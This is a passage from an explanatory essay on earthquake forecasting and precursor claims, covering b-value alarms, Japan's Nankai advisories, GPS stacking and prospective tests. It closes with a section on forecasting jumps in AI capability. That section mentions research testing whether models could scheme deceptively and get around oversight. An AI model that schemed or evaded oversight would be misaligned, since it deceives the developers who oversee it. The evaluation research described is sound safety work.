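where t is the time between them, r is how far apart they are, D describes how evenly earthquakes spread across the map, and m is the magnitude of the earlier earthquake. The method links each earthquake to the earlier one with the smallest η, unless even that value is above a threshold. Each group of linked earthquakes forms a cluster, and any that come before its largest member count as foreshocks.

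Using the earlier earthquake's magnitude makes sense for aftershocks, because a large earthquake affects a wide area for a long time. But a small foreshock has only a short reach, so the method may fail to link it to the mainshock. Prabowo and colleagues tried using the later earthquake's magnitude instead, which is equivalent to running the catalog backward in time. If b is 1, this makes the calculated distance between a magnitude 4 earthquake and a later magnitude 6 earthquake 100 times smaller.

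Researchers tested the standard and reversed methods of identifying foreshocks on 1,000 artificial catalogs from ETAS and 1,000 from a model with added preparation. They knew which earthquakes in these catalogs were foreshocks. The standard method missed some foreshocks when both the foreshocks and the mainshocks were small, and the reversed method missed fewer. The two methods performed about equally well for larger earthquakes. In the real southern California catalog, the reversed method found up to 30% to 40% more foreshocks than the standard method in some magnitude ranges.

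The standard method also undercounted foreshocks in the ETAS catalogs, which included no preparation process, so the extra foreshocks are not evidence of preparation. They do show that a foreshock count depends partly on the counting method. The reversed method cannot identify a foreshock in time for a warning, because it requires the later earthquake's magnitude.

### The b-value traffic light

Gulia and Wiemer proposed a method for recognizing foreshocks that could work while a sequence is under way. In laboratory experiments and on real faults, the b-value tends to fall as stress rises. A large earthquake usually relieves stress on the rock around it, and the b-value of its aftershocks is typically about 20% above the earlier level. If b stays low instead, nearby faults may still be under high stress and a larger earthquake may follow. They suggested a traffic-light system for the period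 after a large earthquake: green if b rises by at least 10%, red if it falls by at least 10%, and yellow in between.

The usual estimate of b is

b = log₁₀(e) / (M̄ − M_c + ΔM/2)

where M̄ is the average magnitude of the earthquakes counted, M_c is the smallest magnitude that the network records reliably, and ΔM is the step to which the catalog rounds magnitudes. The estimate therefore depends on the average magnitude above the cutoff. When b is near 1, a rise of only 0.05 in that average lowers b by 10%, enough to turn the light red.

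Chance alone can produce such a change in b. The standard error of b is about b/√N for N earthquakes. If the background value comes from 250 earthquakes and the current one from 400, their difference has a standard error of about 8%. Even if the true value had not changed, the estimate would fall by 10% or more about one time in nine.

Two earthquake sequences in 2016 inspired the method. In August a magnitude 6.2 earthquake killed about 300 people around Amatrice in central Italy, and a magnitude 6.6 followed near Norcia two months later. Between the two earthquakes, b fell from 1.2 to 1.1 near Amatrice and by nearly 20% near Norcia. After the second, it rose by 20% to 30%. At Kumamoto in Japan, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck 28 hours after a magnitude 6.5. Between those two, b stayed at or below its usual level, and then it rose by 20% to 40%.

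Gulia and Wiemer reported an accuracy of 95% in a test on 58 sequences. Dascher-Cousineau, Lay and Brodsky (2020) break down this figure in *Two Foreshock Sequences Post Gulia and Wiemer (2019)*. The method correctly gave 18 green lights and two red ones, and raised one false alarm. The figure excludes its ten yellow lights. The method was therefore correct in 20 of 21 cases, but giving a green light every time would have been correct in 19, or 90%. Its only two successes in recognizing foreshocks were Amatrice and Kumamoto, the sequences on which the hypothesis was based.

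New cases soon gave the method a fairer test. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, California, on July 4, 2019, and a magnitude 7.1 followed the next day. Gulia and Wiemer (2020), in a conference abstract with the same title as their paper, reported that b had fallen 23% after the first and risen 26% after the second. These changes would have correctly turned the light red and then green, but Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues got red and then yellow when they applied the method.

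The difference came from choices the method leaves to experts, such as which of two broken faults to use and how many hours of incomplete data to discard. Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, choosing at random among reasonable options. Only 7.4% of the runs identified both the foreshocks and the aftershocks correctly. Another 76.7% gave neutral results, and the rest contradicted what had happened.

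In Puerto Rico, the light was red before a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2020, although the researchers had to relax the method's rules to get a result. It stayed red afterwards, but no larger earthquake followed in the five weeks they covered. The method's developers later argued with the researchers over whether the tests had followed the method. The developers alleged six departures from it, and the researchers accepted two but did not change their conclusion.

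The developers have since automated the method so it can give a result within an hour of a magnitude 6 earthquake without expert judgment. They use a newer estimate of b that is less affected by missing small earthquakes. *b-more-incomplete and b-more positive* (2023) applied estimates of this kind to Ridgecrest. The estimates dropped after the first earthquake but returned to their earlier level just before the second, when a warning would have mattered most. Over the whole interval between the two earthquakes, b was still lower than before the first or after the second.

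Biondini, D'Orazio and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy based on temporal variation*, compared alarms based on b with those from ETAS and a simple foreshock rule. The b-value alarms did worse than both when alarms covered a large share of space and time, but better than ETAS when they covered less than 2% to 4%. This suggests b could be useful for rare alarms, though the experiment tested the alarms on past earthquakes. Zhuang and Sornette consider many claims about changes in b poorly supported, and Gulia, Wiemer and Vannucci note that the traffic light needs further tests, ideally fully prospective ones, before forecasters use it officially.

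### Tohoku and Kamchatka

Some foreshocks are major earthquakes themselves. On March 9, 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan. *Relativity of Time in Earthquake Physics* (Guglielmi and Zotov, 2025) counts 63 more shocks in the USGS catalog over the next 51 hours. The magnitude 9.1 Tohoku earthquake followed, and its tsunami caused most of the roughly 18,000 deaths.

The 63 shocks became less frequent over time, as ordinary aftershocks would. If the chance of any larger earthquake was 5% and the b-value was 1, the chance of one as large as Tohoku was about one in 1,300. Mignan found that researchers disagreed about the cause of the shocks even after the Tohoku earthquake. One study attributed them to the aftershock sequence of the magnitude 7.3 earthquake, and another to slow slip on the fault.

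Gulia and Wiemer calculated that b fell from 0.62 to 0.44 between the two earthquakes, which would have meant a red light. But they calculated this eight years later, and had to count earthquakes up to 12 kilometers from the fault instead of the usual 3 because the network could not locate offshore earthquakes precisely. Even with a red light, officials would not have known to expect magnitude 9 rather than 7.5.

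On July 20, 2025, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake followed nine and a half days later and set off tsunami warnings around the Pacific. By the same rough calculation, the chance that one so large would follow the first was about one in 500. Under Omori's law, the daily chance of a triggered earthquake falls to about a ninth of its first-day value by the ninth day, so most of the risk seems to have passed by then. A one-week alert would have ended more than two days before the larger earthquake.

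### Japan gives up on certain prediction

For decades, Japan planned to act on a much clearer signal than a slightly raised probability. In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned that a great earthquake could strike the Tokai region, southwest of Tokyo, at any time. Parliament passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act two years later. The plan depended on the fault slipping slowly before the earthquake and on a dense network of strainmeters detecting the slip. A panel of seismologists would judge the readings, and the Japan Meteorological Agency would report to the prime minister, who could declare a state of warning. Trains would then stop, and schools, banks and many shops would close.

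No prime minister ever issued a declaration. The expected Tokai earthquake did not occur, and other great earthquakes struck Japan without a usable prediction. Strainmeter records from Parkfield and L'Aquila had shown that an earthquake can begin without detectable slip beforehand. In September 2017 a government panel concluded that no method could predict the time, place and size of an earthquake with the certainty the plan required. The law remained in force, but in November the agency replaced its Tokai predictions with information about changes in risk along the whole Nankai Trough, the offshore fault zone running southwest from Tokai to Kyushu.

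After a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto in 2016, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned of strong aftershocks. Gulia and Wiemer write that its protocol did not consider the small chance of a larger earthquake, so the agency did not warn the public about one before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck 28 hours later.

Under the new system, an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the Nankai zone can lead to a week-long advisory, during which people should check their supplies and escape routes but otherwise carry on as usual. Evacuation is more expensive, so the government reserves it for when another large earthquake is more likely. After an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on part of the fault, it would ask residents who could not escape a tsunami in time to leave in advance.

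### The advisories of 2024 and 2025

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first Nankai Trough advisory on August 8, 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. It put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week at about one in several hundred. The estimate came from a worldwide count of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more between 1904 and 2014, six of which were followed within seven days by a nearby earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. That is about one in 240, but with only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 650 to one in 110.

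Officials described the risk as several times higher than normal. The official probability of a great Nankai earthquake was then 70% to 80% within 30 years, or about one in 1,000 in any given week. But that figure relied on the time-predictable model, which had failed at Parkfield. In 2025 the government's earthquake committee also published an estimate of 20% to 50% from a different method, which implies a weekly chance of one in 7,000 to one in 2,300. By that estimate, the August earthquake had raised the risk roughly 10 to 30 times. The stated odds for that week were more useful to residents than the comparison with normal, because they did not depend on which baseline was used.

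The public response went beyond the advisory's recommendations. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida canceled a trip to Central Asia, and shoppers emptied some shelves of water and rice. Bullet trains slowed on part of the line between Tokyo and Osaka, and the resort town of Shirahama closed its beaches at the height of the summer holidays. No great earthquake had occurred by August 15, when the government ended its call for special caution.

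Northern Japan has a separate system, which the government started in December 2022 for the trenches off Hokkaido and northeastern Honshu. The Tohoku foreshock was one reason for it, and another was a pair of 1963 earthquakes near the Kuril Islands, a magnitude 7.0 followed within a day by a magnitude 8.5. The agency issued the system's first advisory early on December 9, 2025, a few hours after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori. The advisory gave about a one-in-100 chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week and covered 182 municipalities from Hokkaido to Chiba, near Tokyo. Officials advised people to keep emergency bags within reach and sleep ready to leave at once, but did not ask them to evacuate. No earthquake of magnitude 8 or more occurred that week.

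Neither outcome shows that the odds were wrong. If the true chances were one in 240 and one in 100, both weeks would pass without a great earthquake more than 98% of the time. Showing that one in 100 is too high would take about 300 advisories in a row from the northern system with no great earthquake. The government expected to issue one about every two years, so this would take about 600 years. Seismologists can check the odds much sooner by pooling earthquakes from around the world, but only if the trenches off Japan behave like trenches elsewhere.

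Such low odds can still justify cheap precautions, by the same comparison of costs and benefits that counted against evacuating L'Aquila. A packed bag costs almost nothing and remains useful after the advisory ends. Closing beaches for a week in August is expensive for a resort town, and at odds of one in 240, the town would close them about 240 times for each great earthquake that struck during a closure.

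## Precursor claims from GPS, satellites and machine learning, 2011–2026

In July 2023, two geophysicists in France, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, reported in *Science* that faults slip faster and faster, on average, during the two hours before a large earthquake, and that GPS stations had recorded the movement. Their paper revived the idea of using slow slip as a warning of a great earthquake, which Japan had stopped relying on six years earlier.

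Bletery and Nocquet made the strongest precursor claim in years. They used nearly every suitable GPS record instead of picking striking cases, checked quiet periods, and published their data and code. The same questions apply to their claim and the others made since 2011: how the researchers chose the earthquakes, what they found at quiet times, what baseline they beat, and whether they chose their rule before seeing the data.

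### Adding up 3,026 GPS records

A few millimeters of movement at one GPS station is lost in the noise. If thousands of stations all move slightly in the direction that slip on a fault would push them, however, the sum may show it. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, describe the method, called stacking:

1. They took positions at five-minute intervals from stations within 500 kilometers of 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, covering the 48 hours before each one.
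2. For each station, they calculated how it would move if a small patch of fault slipped where the earthquake was about to start, in the same direction as the earthquake.
3. At each time step, they multiplied the recorded movement by the expected one. The result (a dot product) is positive if the station moved the expected way, negative if it moved the opposite way, and zero if it moved at right angles.
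4. They divided each result by a measure of the station's noise and added up all 3,026 records.

In symbols, the stack at time t is

S(t) = Σ u(t) · g / σ²

where u is the recorded movement, g the expected movement and σ the noise. Stations close to the earthquake have a larger g, so they count for more.

The stack fluctuated for 46 hours and then rose during the last two. Bletery and Nocquet measured the rise by smoothing the curve and dividing its last value by its highest earlier value, which gave 1.82. They repeated the calculation for 100,000 sets of randomly chosen times. Only 0.3% gave a ratio as high, and 0.03% also had as long an unbroken rise at the end.

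The slip needed to produce the signal is equivalent, on average, to an earthquake of about magnitude 6.3, which is 9% of the size of a magnitude 7. Strainmeters at Parkfield would have detected slip equivalent to magnitude 3.2, about 1/16,000 of the size of the mainshock, but they recorded none. The two results are compatible only if the slip before an earthquake increases much faster than earthquake size, or if it occurs before only some earthquakes. Bletery and Nocquet say their data cannot settle either point because the signal is too faint to see before an individual earthquake.

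The study is also of limited use for warnings. Roland Bürgmann, a geophysicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Owen for *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* (2023) that the study would have been impossible without knowing the earthquakes' times, locations and sizes.

### Noise shared between stations

Within days, the geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard reran the published code. GPS stations in a region often share errors, because a mistake in a satellite's orbit or in the atmospheric correction can make all the stations seem to move together. When Bradley and Hubbard removed this shared movement, known as common-mode noise, the two-hour signal disappeared. In a second post, listed in their *Research analyses*, they produced the same signal using only noise from distant stations.

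A few of the 90 earthquakes dominate the stack, which makes shared noise less likely to cancel out across different places and years. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Baja California in 2010 has about 20% of the weight, and a 2014 earthquake off northern California and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake together have another 20%. Without these three, the signal weakens greatly. By the usual formula for weighted averages (one divided by the sum of the squared weights), the stack contains only about as much independent information as 12 equally weighted earthquakes. A chance drift in the right direction before two or three of the most heavily weighted earthquakes could produce much of the rise.

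Bletery and Nocquet confirmed the main criticism. For the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations, they averaged the movements recorded more than 200 kilometers away and subtracted that average from every record. The signal vanished, and the subtracted average produced a similar signal by itself.

They answered that this filter might also remove the signal of real slip, since slip moves distant stations a little too. To test this, they added an artificial slip signal to noise from the previous day. The filter erased the artificial signal, and much of it ended up in what was removed as noise. But they reported that the result depended heavily on which stretch of noise they used, and that the filter usually made an artificial signal easier to see. The test shows that the filter can hide real slip, but not that it did so here.

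Bletery and Nocquet also tried to estimate how often noise alone would produce so high a ratio:

| What they changed | How often the ratio was as high |
|---|---|
| Random times at the same stations | 0.3% |
| Random shifts in the timing of each earthquake's fluctuations | 0.2% |
| Expected movements shuffled among the stations for each earthquake | 6.5% |
| The same shuffle, without the Tohoku earthquake | 8% |

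The shuffles are most relevant to Bradley and Hubbard's objection. They keep the recorded movements, including any noise the stations share, but no longer pair each station's movement with the one expected there. A signal from real slip should depend on that pairing. Yet the shuffled data gave a typical ratio of 1.23, and at least 6.5% of shuffles did as well as the real arrangement, which is too many to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

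Two other tests supported real slip. The ratio was highest when the calculation placed the slip at the true starting points, and it stayed high only when the assumed slip direction was within about 30 degrees of the true one. The direction result is weaker evidence than it seems, because reversing the slip direction reverses every expected movement, so any rise in the stack, including one caused by noise, must turn into a fall. The location result is harder to explain without real slip, but all these tests reexamine the same two-hour rise, so they cannot confirm it as independently as new earthquakes could.

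### Leaks from the earthquake and a false signal in Turkey

Another possible explanation is that the earthquake itself contaminated the earlier data. GPS software typically runs through a record forward and then backward, so a sudden jump could affect the positions calculated for the minutes before it. Bletery and Nocquet considered this unlikely because the software they used lets a station's position change by many meters between readings, so it would do little to smooth out a jump. They also replaced the expected movements with the actual jumps. This should have strengthened a signal caused by leakage, but the signal disappeared. They could not exclude subtler contamination through the satellite clocks and orbits, because every test used data from the same laboratory in Nevada.

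*Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey in February 2023 and found a clearer processing error. Stacked records from 24 stations appeared to show slip accelerating for several hours before the earthquake, reaching the equivalent of magnitude 7.0. The ratio was 3.67, twice that of the global stack, and none of 192 imaginary earthquakes at other times came close to it. The apparent signal was strongest at the earthquake's true starting point and remained after the removal of common-mode noise.

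The apparent acceleration was still an artifact of the data processing. The earthquake struck at 1:17 a.m. Universal Time, and the team had first processed each day's GPS data separately. This method can introduce slight jumps in satellite orbits and clocks at midnight, and two of the most heavily weighted stations showed a step there. When the team processed the two days continuously, the acceleration vanished.

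The imaginary earthquakes did not reveal the problem because their times were random. Only about 15 of the 192 would have had midnight within the last hour and 50 minutes, the period that determines the ratio. A better control would have used the same time of day. Wang and colleagues suggest that midnight steps may also have affected the data for some of the 90 earthquakes in the original study. About one earthquake in 12 strikes within two hours after midnight, so seven or eight of the 90 could have the problem, but nobody has shown that it explains the global signal.

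### What happened when the stack grew

In their original paper, Bletery and Nocquet also reported an unusual regular oscillation before the Tohoku earthquake. They later found that slow movement after the large foreshock two days before the earthquake had distorted their measurement of the oscillation, and they withdrew the claim that it was a possible precursor. Hirose, Kato and Kimura (2024), in *Did Short‐Term Preseismic Crustal Deformation Precede the 2011 Great Tohoku‐Oki Earthquake?*, applied the stacking method to data from instruments that measure ground tilt. According to Bletery and Nocquet, Hirose and colleagues found no evidence of slow slip, and any slip that did occur was smaller than the equivalent of magnitude 6.4.

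Adding newer earthquakes was a fairer test because the method already existed. With 109 earthquakes and 5,015 records, the ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.1, which counts in favor of the signal. But the stack now fell in the last few minutes, ending the long unbroken rise behind the original 0.03% figure. Bletery and Nocquet concluded that the length of the rise was probably a poor measure. They also left out one station near the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan, because small changes in the earthquake's estimated location greatly changed that station's effect on the stack. Including the station gave a ratio of 2.06, so the choice made little difference.

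The update was not fully prospective, because only one of the four most heavily weighted new earthquakes, Noto, struck after the original paper appeared. The two sides debated the claim publicly in February 2025, in an event listed on Temblor's *Webinars* page, but the claim remained unresolved in late 2026. A convincing test would fix the stations, processing, noise filter and measure of success now, and apply them only to later earthquakes.

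### Electrons above Tohoku

GPS signals can also reveal changes in the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere with many free electrons. GPS satellites broadcast on two radio frequencies, which the ionosphere delays by different amounts. Comparing the delays gives the number of electrons along the signal's path, called the total electron content.

In 2011 Kosuke Heki of Hokkaido University reported that electron content in the ionosphere above the Tohoku earthquake's rupture rose by up to nearly 10%, starting about 40 minutes before the earthquake. He found similar rises before the great earthquakes in Sumatra in 2004 and Chile in 2010. *A Critical Review of Ground Based Observations of Earthquake Precursors* mentions an earlier example, an ionospheric disturbance recorded in Colorado two hours before the great Alaska earthquake of 1964. It also notes that many observations come from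 a single earthquake, and that researchers have reproduced only a few of them on other earthquakes.

Heki's anomaly is the difference between the measured electron content and an estimate of its normal value. The normal value changes all day with the sun and the satellite's position, so Heki estimated it by fitting a smooth curve to data from before and after the earthquake, leaving out the period around it. A great undersea earthquake lifts the sea surface and sends sound waves upward, which disturb the ionosphere and can reduce its electron content for tens of minutes. In 2013 Masashi Kamogawa and Yoshihiro Kakinami argued that this drop after the earthquake had pulled the curve down and made normal values before the earthquake look high.

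For example, suppose the electron content is steady at 20 units until the earthquake and 18 units afterward. A researcher joins the two levels with a straight line that starts 40 minutes before the earthquake and ends 20 minutes after it. At the moment of the earthquake the line is at 18.7, so the true value of 20 appears to be 7% too high. This false anomaly grows steadily from zero over the 40 minutes before the earthquake, as a precursor might.

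Heki and a colleague responded in 2015 with a method that looked for sudden upward bends without using data from after the earthquake, and reported them before eight great earthquakes. This removed the first objection but did not establish how often such bends occur on other days, since solar activity can also cause them. In 2021 two other researchers, Eisenbeis and Occhipinti, again concluded that the enhancement was an artifact of the analysis. Even if the enhancement is real, any version of the method that needs data from after the earthquake cannot be used to issue a warning.

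### From laboratory faults to natural ones

Machine learning has worked well on laboratory faults a few centimeters long. In experiments at Pennsylvania State University, a machine squeezes a layer of glass beads or powdered rock between blocks and pushes the blocks sideways. The layer sticks, slips suddenly and sticks again, while sensors record the faint sounds it makes. In 2017 Bertrand Rouet-Leduc and colleagues trained a program on part of such a recording. Given a short stretch of sound from a later part, the program accurately estimated the time left before the next slip, even when that slip was far off.

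The program was trained on recordings of the same small laboratory fault failing many times under nearly constant conditions, with sensors almost touching it. A natural fault may take centuries to complete one cycle, so nobody has modern instrument records spanning even two large earthquakes on the same stretch of fault. The sensors are also usually kilometers away, and ocean waves, weather and traffic add noise. *Remotely sensing stress evolution in solids* (Shakibay Senobari, 2025) reports that attempts to extend the laboratory methods to tectonic earthquakes have had mixed results and often generalize poorly.

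The closest natural equivalent to the laboratory machine may be the 2018 summit collapse at Kīlauea volcano in Hawaii. It produced more than 60 similar earthquakes of about magnitude 5, one every day or two, which is enough to train and test a method. But a collapsing caldera behaves more like the laboratory machine than like the San Andreas fault, where the next large rupture may start in a different place from the last.

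### Seismic noise before five earthquakes

Shakibay Senobari tried to carry the laboratory result over with a simple formula instead of a trained program. Stress opens and closes small cracks, which changes how well rock transmits vibrations of different frequencies. The formula therefore compares the strength of background vibrations in two neighboring frequency bands:

SSF(t, f) = log [ P(t, f) / P(t, f + Δf) ]

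Here P is the power in a narrow band at time t, and Δf is the small step to the next band. If a passing truck doubles the power in both bands, the ratio stays the same. In the laboratory and at Kīlauea, the low-frequency values changed almost steadily as stress built up and jumped back at each failure, so the formula seems to track stress in those settings.

The paper then shows unusual values in the days before five earthquakes: Denali in Alaska (2002), Gorkha in Nepal (2015), Pawnee in Oklahoma (2016), a magnitude 6.9 at Kīlauea (2018) and the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. The processing uses only data from before each moment, which avoids the problem with Heki's curve, and the frequency settings are the same for all five. The other choices are much looser:

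- **Earthquakes.** Shakibay Senobari selected well-documented earthquakes, eight in all including Tohoku, Maule in Chile and one in Peru.
- **Records.** Seismometers record three directions of motion, and the plots for the five earthquakes show only the direction with the most visible anomaly. For Tohoku, about half of 14 nearby stations showed a clear change.
- **Signal.** Values can rise to a maximum or fall to a minimum, in any of about 100 or more frequency bands, and the anomaly can begin days or months beforehand.
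- **Smoothing.** For Tohoku and Maule, the smoothing was heavier, "to improve visual clarity".

With this much freedom, chance alone can produce a convincing plot. Suppose a plot covers ten days and an extreme value in the last 12 hours counts as a precursor. A random trace has a 5% chance of reaching its maximum in that period and a 5% chance of reaching its minimum, or 10% in total. If the bands and directions provide 30 independent traces, the chance that at least one shows a "precursor" is 96%.

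Only a long record from periods without large earthquakes could show whether the observed anomalies are rarer than that. Shakibay Senobari plots more than two years of data for Tohoku and for Peru, but does not report how often similar extremes occurred without an earthquake. The Peru record contains another strong excursion, about 650 days before the magnitude 8.0 earthquake, which went in the opposite direction and coincided with a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in the region. The paper presents this excursion as further support, but it would have been a false alarm under a rule for predicting magnitude 8 earthquakes.

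The Turkish record also rises and falls every day. Shakibay Senobari suggests tides or daily bursts of slow slip as the cause, but traffic and machinery could also produce a daily cycle. Shakibay Senobari presents the work as a new method rather than a usable precursor, and has applied for a patent on detecting precursors this way. The code is public, so others can run the same formula on years of data from the same stations. The next step is to choose one band, direction and threshold and count every alarm.

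### The trial in China

A University of Texas team won an earthquake forecasting contest in China that counted false alarms. Its program, trained on five years of earlier records, issued a forecast each week for about seven months, so it could not adjust its predictions after an earthquake. According to the university's 2023 announcement, the program correctly predicted 14 earthquakes, within about 200 miles of the stated place and close to the stated magnitude. It missed one and gave eight false alarms.

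Those numbers fit 30 weekly forecasts, of which 14 were hits, seven were correct all-clears and nine were wrong, which gives the 70% success rate the university reported. Alarms therefore covered 22 of the 30 weeks. Choosing 22 weeks at random would catch at least 14 of the 15 earthquake weeks about 2% of the time. For a single method tested once, that would be fairly good evidence of skill.

But the Texas program came first among about 600 entries. If all of them had raised alarms at random in 22 weeks, about ten would have done as well by luck. Having to name a place makes a lucky result less likely, but by less than it seems, because a circle with a 200-mile radius covers more land than Italy and earthquakes in southwestern China keep striking along the same fault zones. The targets were also mostly moderate or small earthquakes, which are common there and often follow one another. The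 program needs to be compared with a simple rule that uses the region's past earthquakes to pick the most likely place each week, and the announced score does not include that comparison. The program would also need to repeat its result in a new trial, without being picked afterward from about 600 entries.

### Neural networks and ETAS

Other researchers apply neural networks to the earthquake catalog itself. A network can learn from the data how earthquakes trigger one another, instead of using ETAS's fixed formula, and can process very large catalogs quickly. Some networks have matched or beaten versions of ETAS on particular catalogs, but the comparison depends on how well the researchers fitted ETAS. Samuel Stockman and colleagues built a shared benchmark, EarthquakeNPP, from California catalogs covering 1971 to 2021, and none of the neural models they tested beat a properly fitted ETAS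 model.

A better aftershock forecast would not necessarily help to predict large earthquakes. ETAS cannot determine from recent activity whether the next earthquake is likely to be large. A network that could do so would provide the kind of information that precursor researchers have sought for decades.

Two groups used neural networks in 2026 to test whether an earthquake's magnitude depends on earlier earthquakes, and they disagreed. Zhuang and Sornette report that Zhan and colleagues trained their models on high-quality California catalogs and found no significant sign of dependence. Berman and colleagues concluded that magnitudes do depend on earlier earthquakes. The main difficulty is that catalogs miss small earthquakes just after a large one, which makes large earthquakes seem to follow large ones even if the true magnitudes are random. Zhan and colleagues first checked with artificial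 catalogs that their method could distinguish this effect from real dependence. Zhuang and Sornette think a strong, practically useful dependence is unlikely but a subtle one is still possible.

### Results of the prospective tests

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) runs the kind of test that most of these claims have not undergone. Its forerunner in California collected finished forecasts for 2006 to 2010. Each forecast divided the state into small squares and gave the expected number of earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more in each square. The most successful model, by Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, assumed that larger earthquakes would strike where small ones had been frequent. It used no physical precursor, and it did better than models based on mapped faults or measured rates of ground deformation.

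CSEP has since tested hundreds of models and model versions in several countries, including forecasts updated daily. According to Zhuang and Sornette, the best performers have almost always been variants of ETAS that also account for some places having more earthquakes than others. Some newer variants let the size of a triggered earthquake depend on the earthquake that triggered it. These may do better than standard ETAS, but the evidence so far comes from tests on past data.

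Zhuang and Sornette describe how to include a GPS, ionospheric or seismic-noise signal in such a test. Researchers would make a second version of ETAS that also uses the signal, restricted to measurements available before each forecast, and calculate its information gain over ordinary ETAS. In July 2026, Zhuang and Sornette wrote that no non-seismic precursor had consistently shown predictive skill or become part of official forecasting. No successful prospective test had changed that by December.

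A weak precursor would take a long time to confirm. Suppose a signal adds an information gain of 0.1 per earthquake, which raises the typical probability by about 11%, and the gain varies between earthquakes with a standard deviation of 1. Researchers would need nearly 400 earthquakes to distinguish that gain from zero at the usual 95% level. About 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur worldwide each year, so recording that many would take more than 20 years, even with instruments around every one.

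## Claims that jumps in AI capability will show in earlier trends

AI developers also want to predict large changes. New language models sometimes gain an ability, such as breaking into computer systems, sooner than people expected. Some researchers think such jumps will show beforehand in measurements that change smoothly from one model to the next. Others rely on tests of easier abilities that a model should acquire before the dangerous ones. Faults and software have little in common physically, so the earthquake record is no evidence about whether AI jumps have precursors. But the checks that exposed weak earthquake claims are mostly statistical, and they apply to any signal picked out from a short record of rare events.

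### The measurements and the claims

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures the result of the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which in symbols is

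loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a test text before seeing it, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Better models have lower losses.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the strongest recent claim for this measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* called progress in prediction "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI", published the losses of OpenAI's models and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Each developer would adopt limits on loss and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed in part, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend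 on reinforcement learning and has drawbacks as a limit.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), METR originally found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take people a month. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

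AI developers use such measurements to set thresholds in their safety frameworks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a new model against "critical capability levels", at which Google thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Since 2024, Google's framework has also called for tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one of these levels.

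Some tests check for abilities that a more dangerous ability supposedly requires. A Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, does this for scheming, in which a model deceptively pursues a goal its developer does not share. Its tests measure whether a model can work out the setting it is running in and get around oversight. According to the paper, a model that fails them "very likely isn't capable of successfully scheming in deployment".

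This reasoning is stronger than the reasoning behind most earthquake precursor claims. An earthquake does not need foreshocks, and the 2004 Parkfield earthquake had none. But if scheming requires these abilities, a model without them cannot scheme successfully. Failing the tests would therefore rule out the danger for that model, though passing them would not show how soon the danger might arrive. The reasoning is weakest where researchers have to judge which abilities are necessary, because a model might succeed in a way they did not consider.

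### The case against expecting a warning

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event before the arrival of human-level AI would make people agree that it was close. A fire alarm lets everyone in a building know that everyone else has been warned too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected AI progress to produce only ambiguous signs, which experts could keep dismissing.

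Yudkowsky gave examples of experts who failed to foresee their own breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he achieved it. In 1939, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at 10%, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky chose these examples knowing how they turned out, which is also a flaw in many precursor claims. They therefore show that experts can fail to foresee a breakthrough, but not how often this happens.

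A dispute over "emergent abilities" made the question more precise. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They argued that nobody could have predicted these gains by extrapolating from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 that the scoring method had often created the jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the model solves the problem with probability p¹⁰:

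| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who scores individual steps will see steady progress long before the model solves many problems. This supports the search for early signs, but only on tasks that somebody has thought to measure and can break into steps. The jump is still real, since an attack on a computer works or fails, and nine correct steps out of ten may be useless to the attacker.

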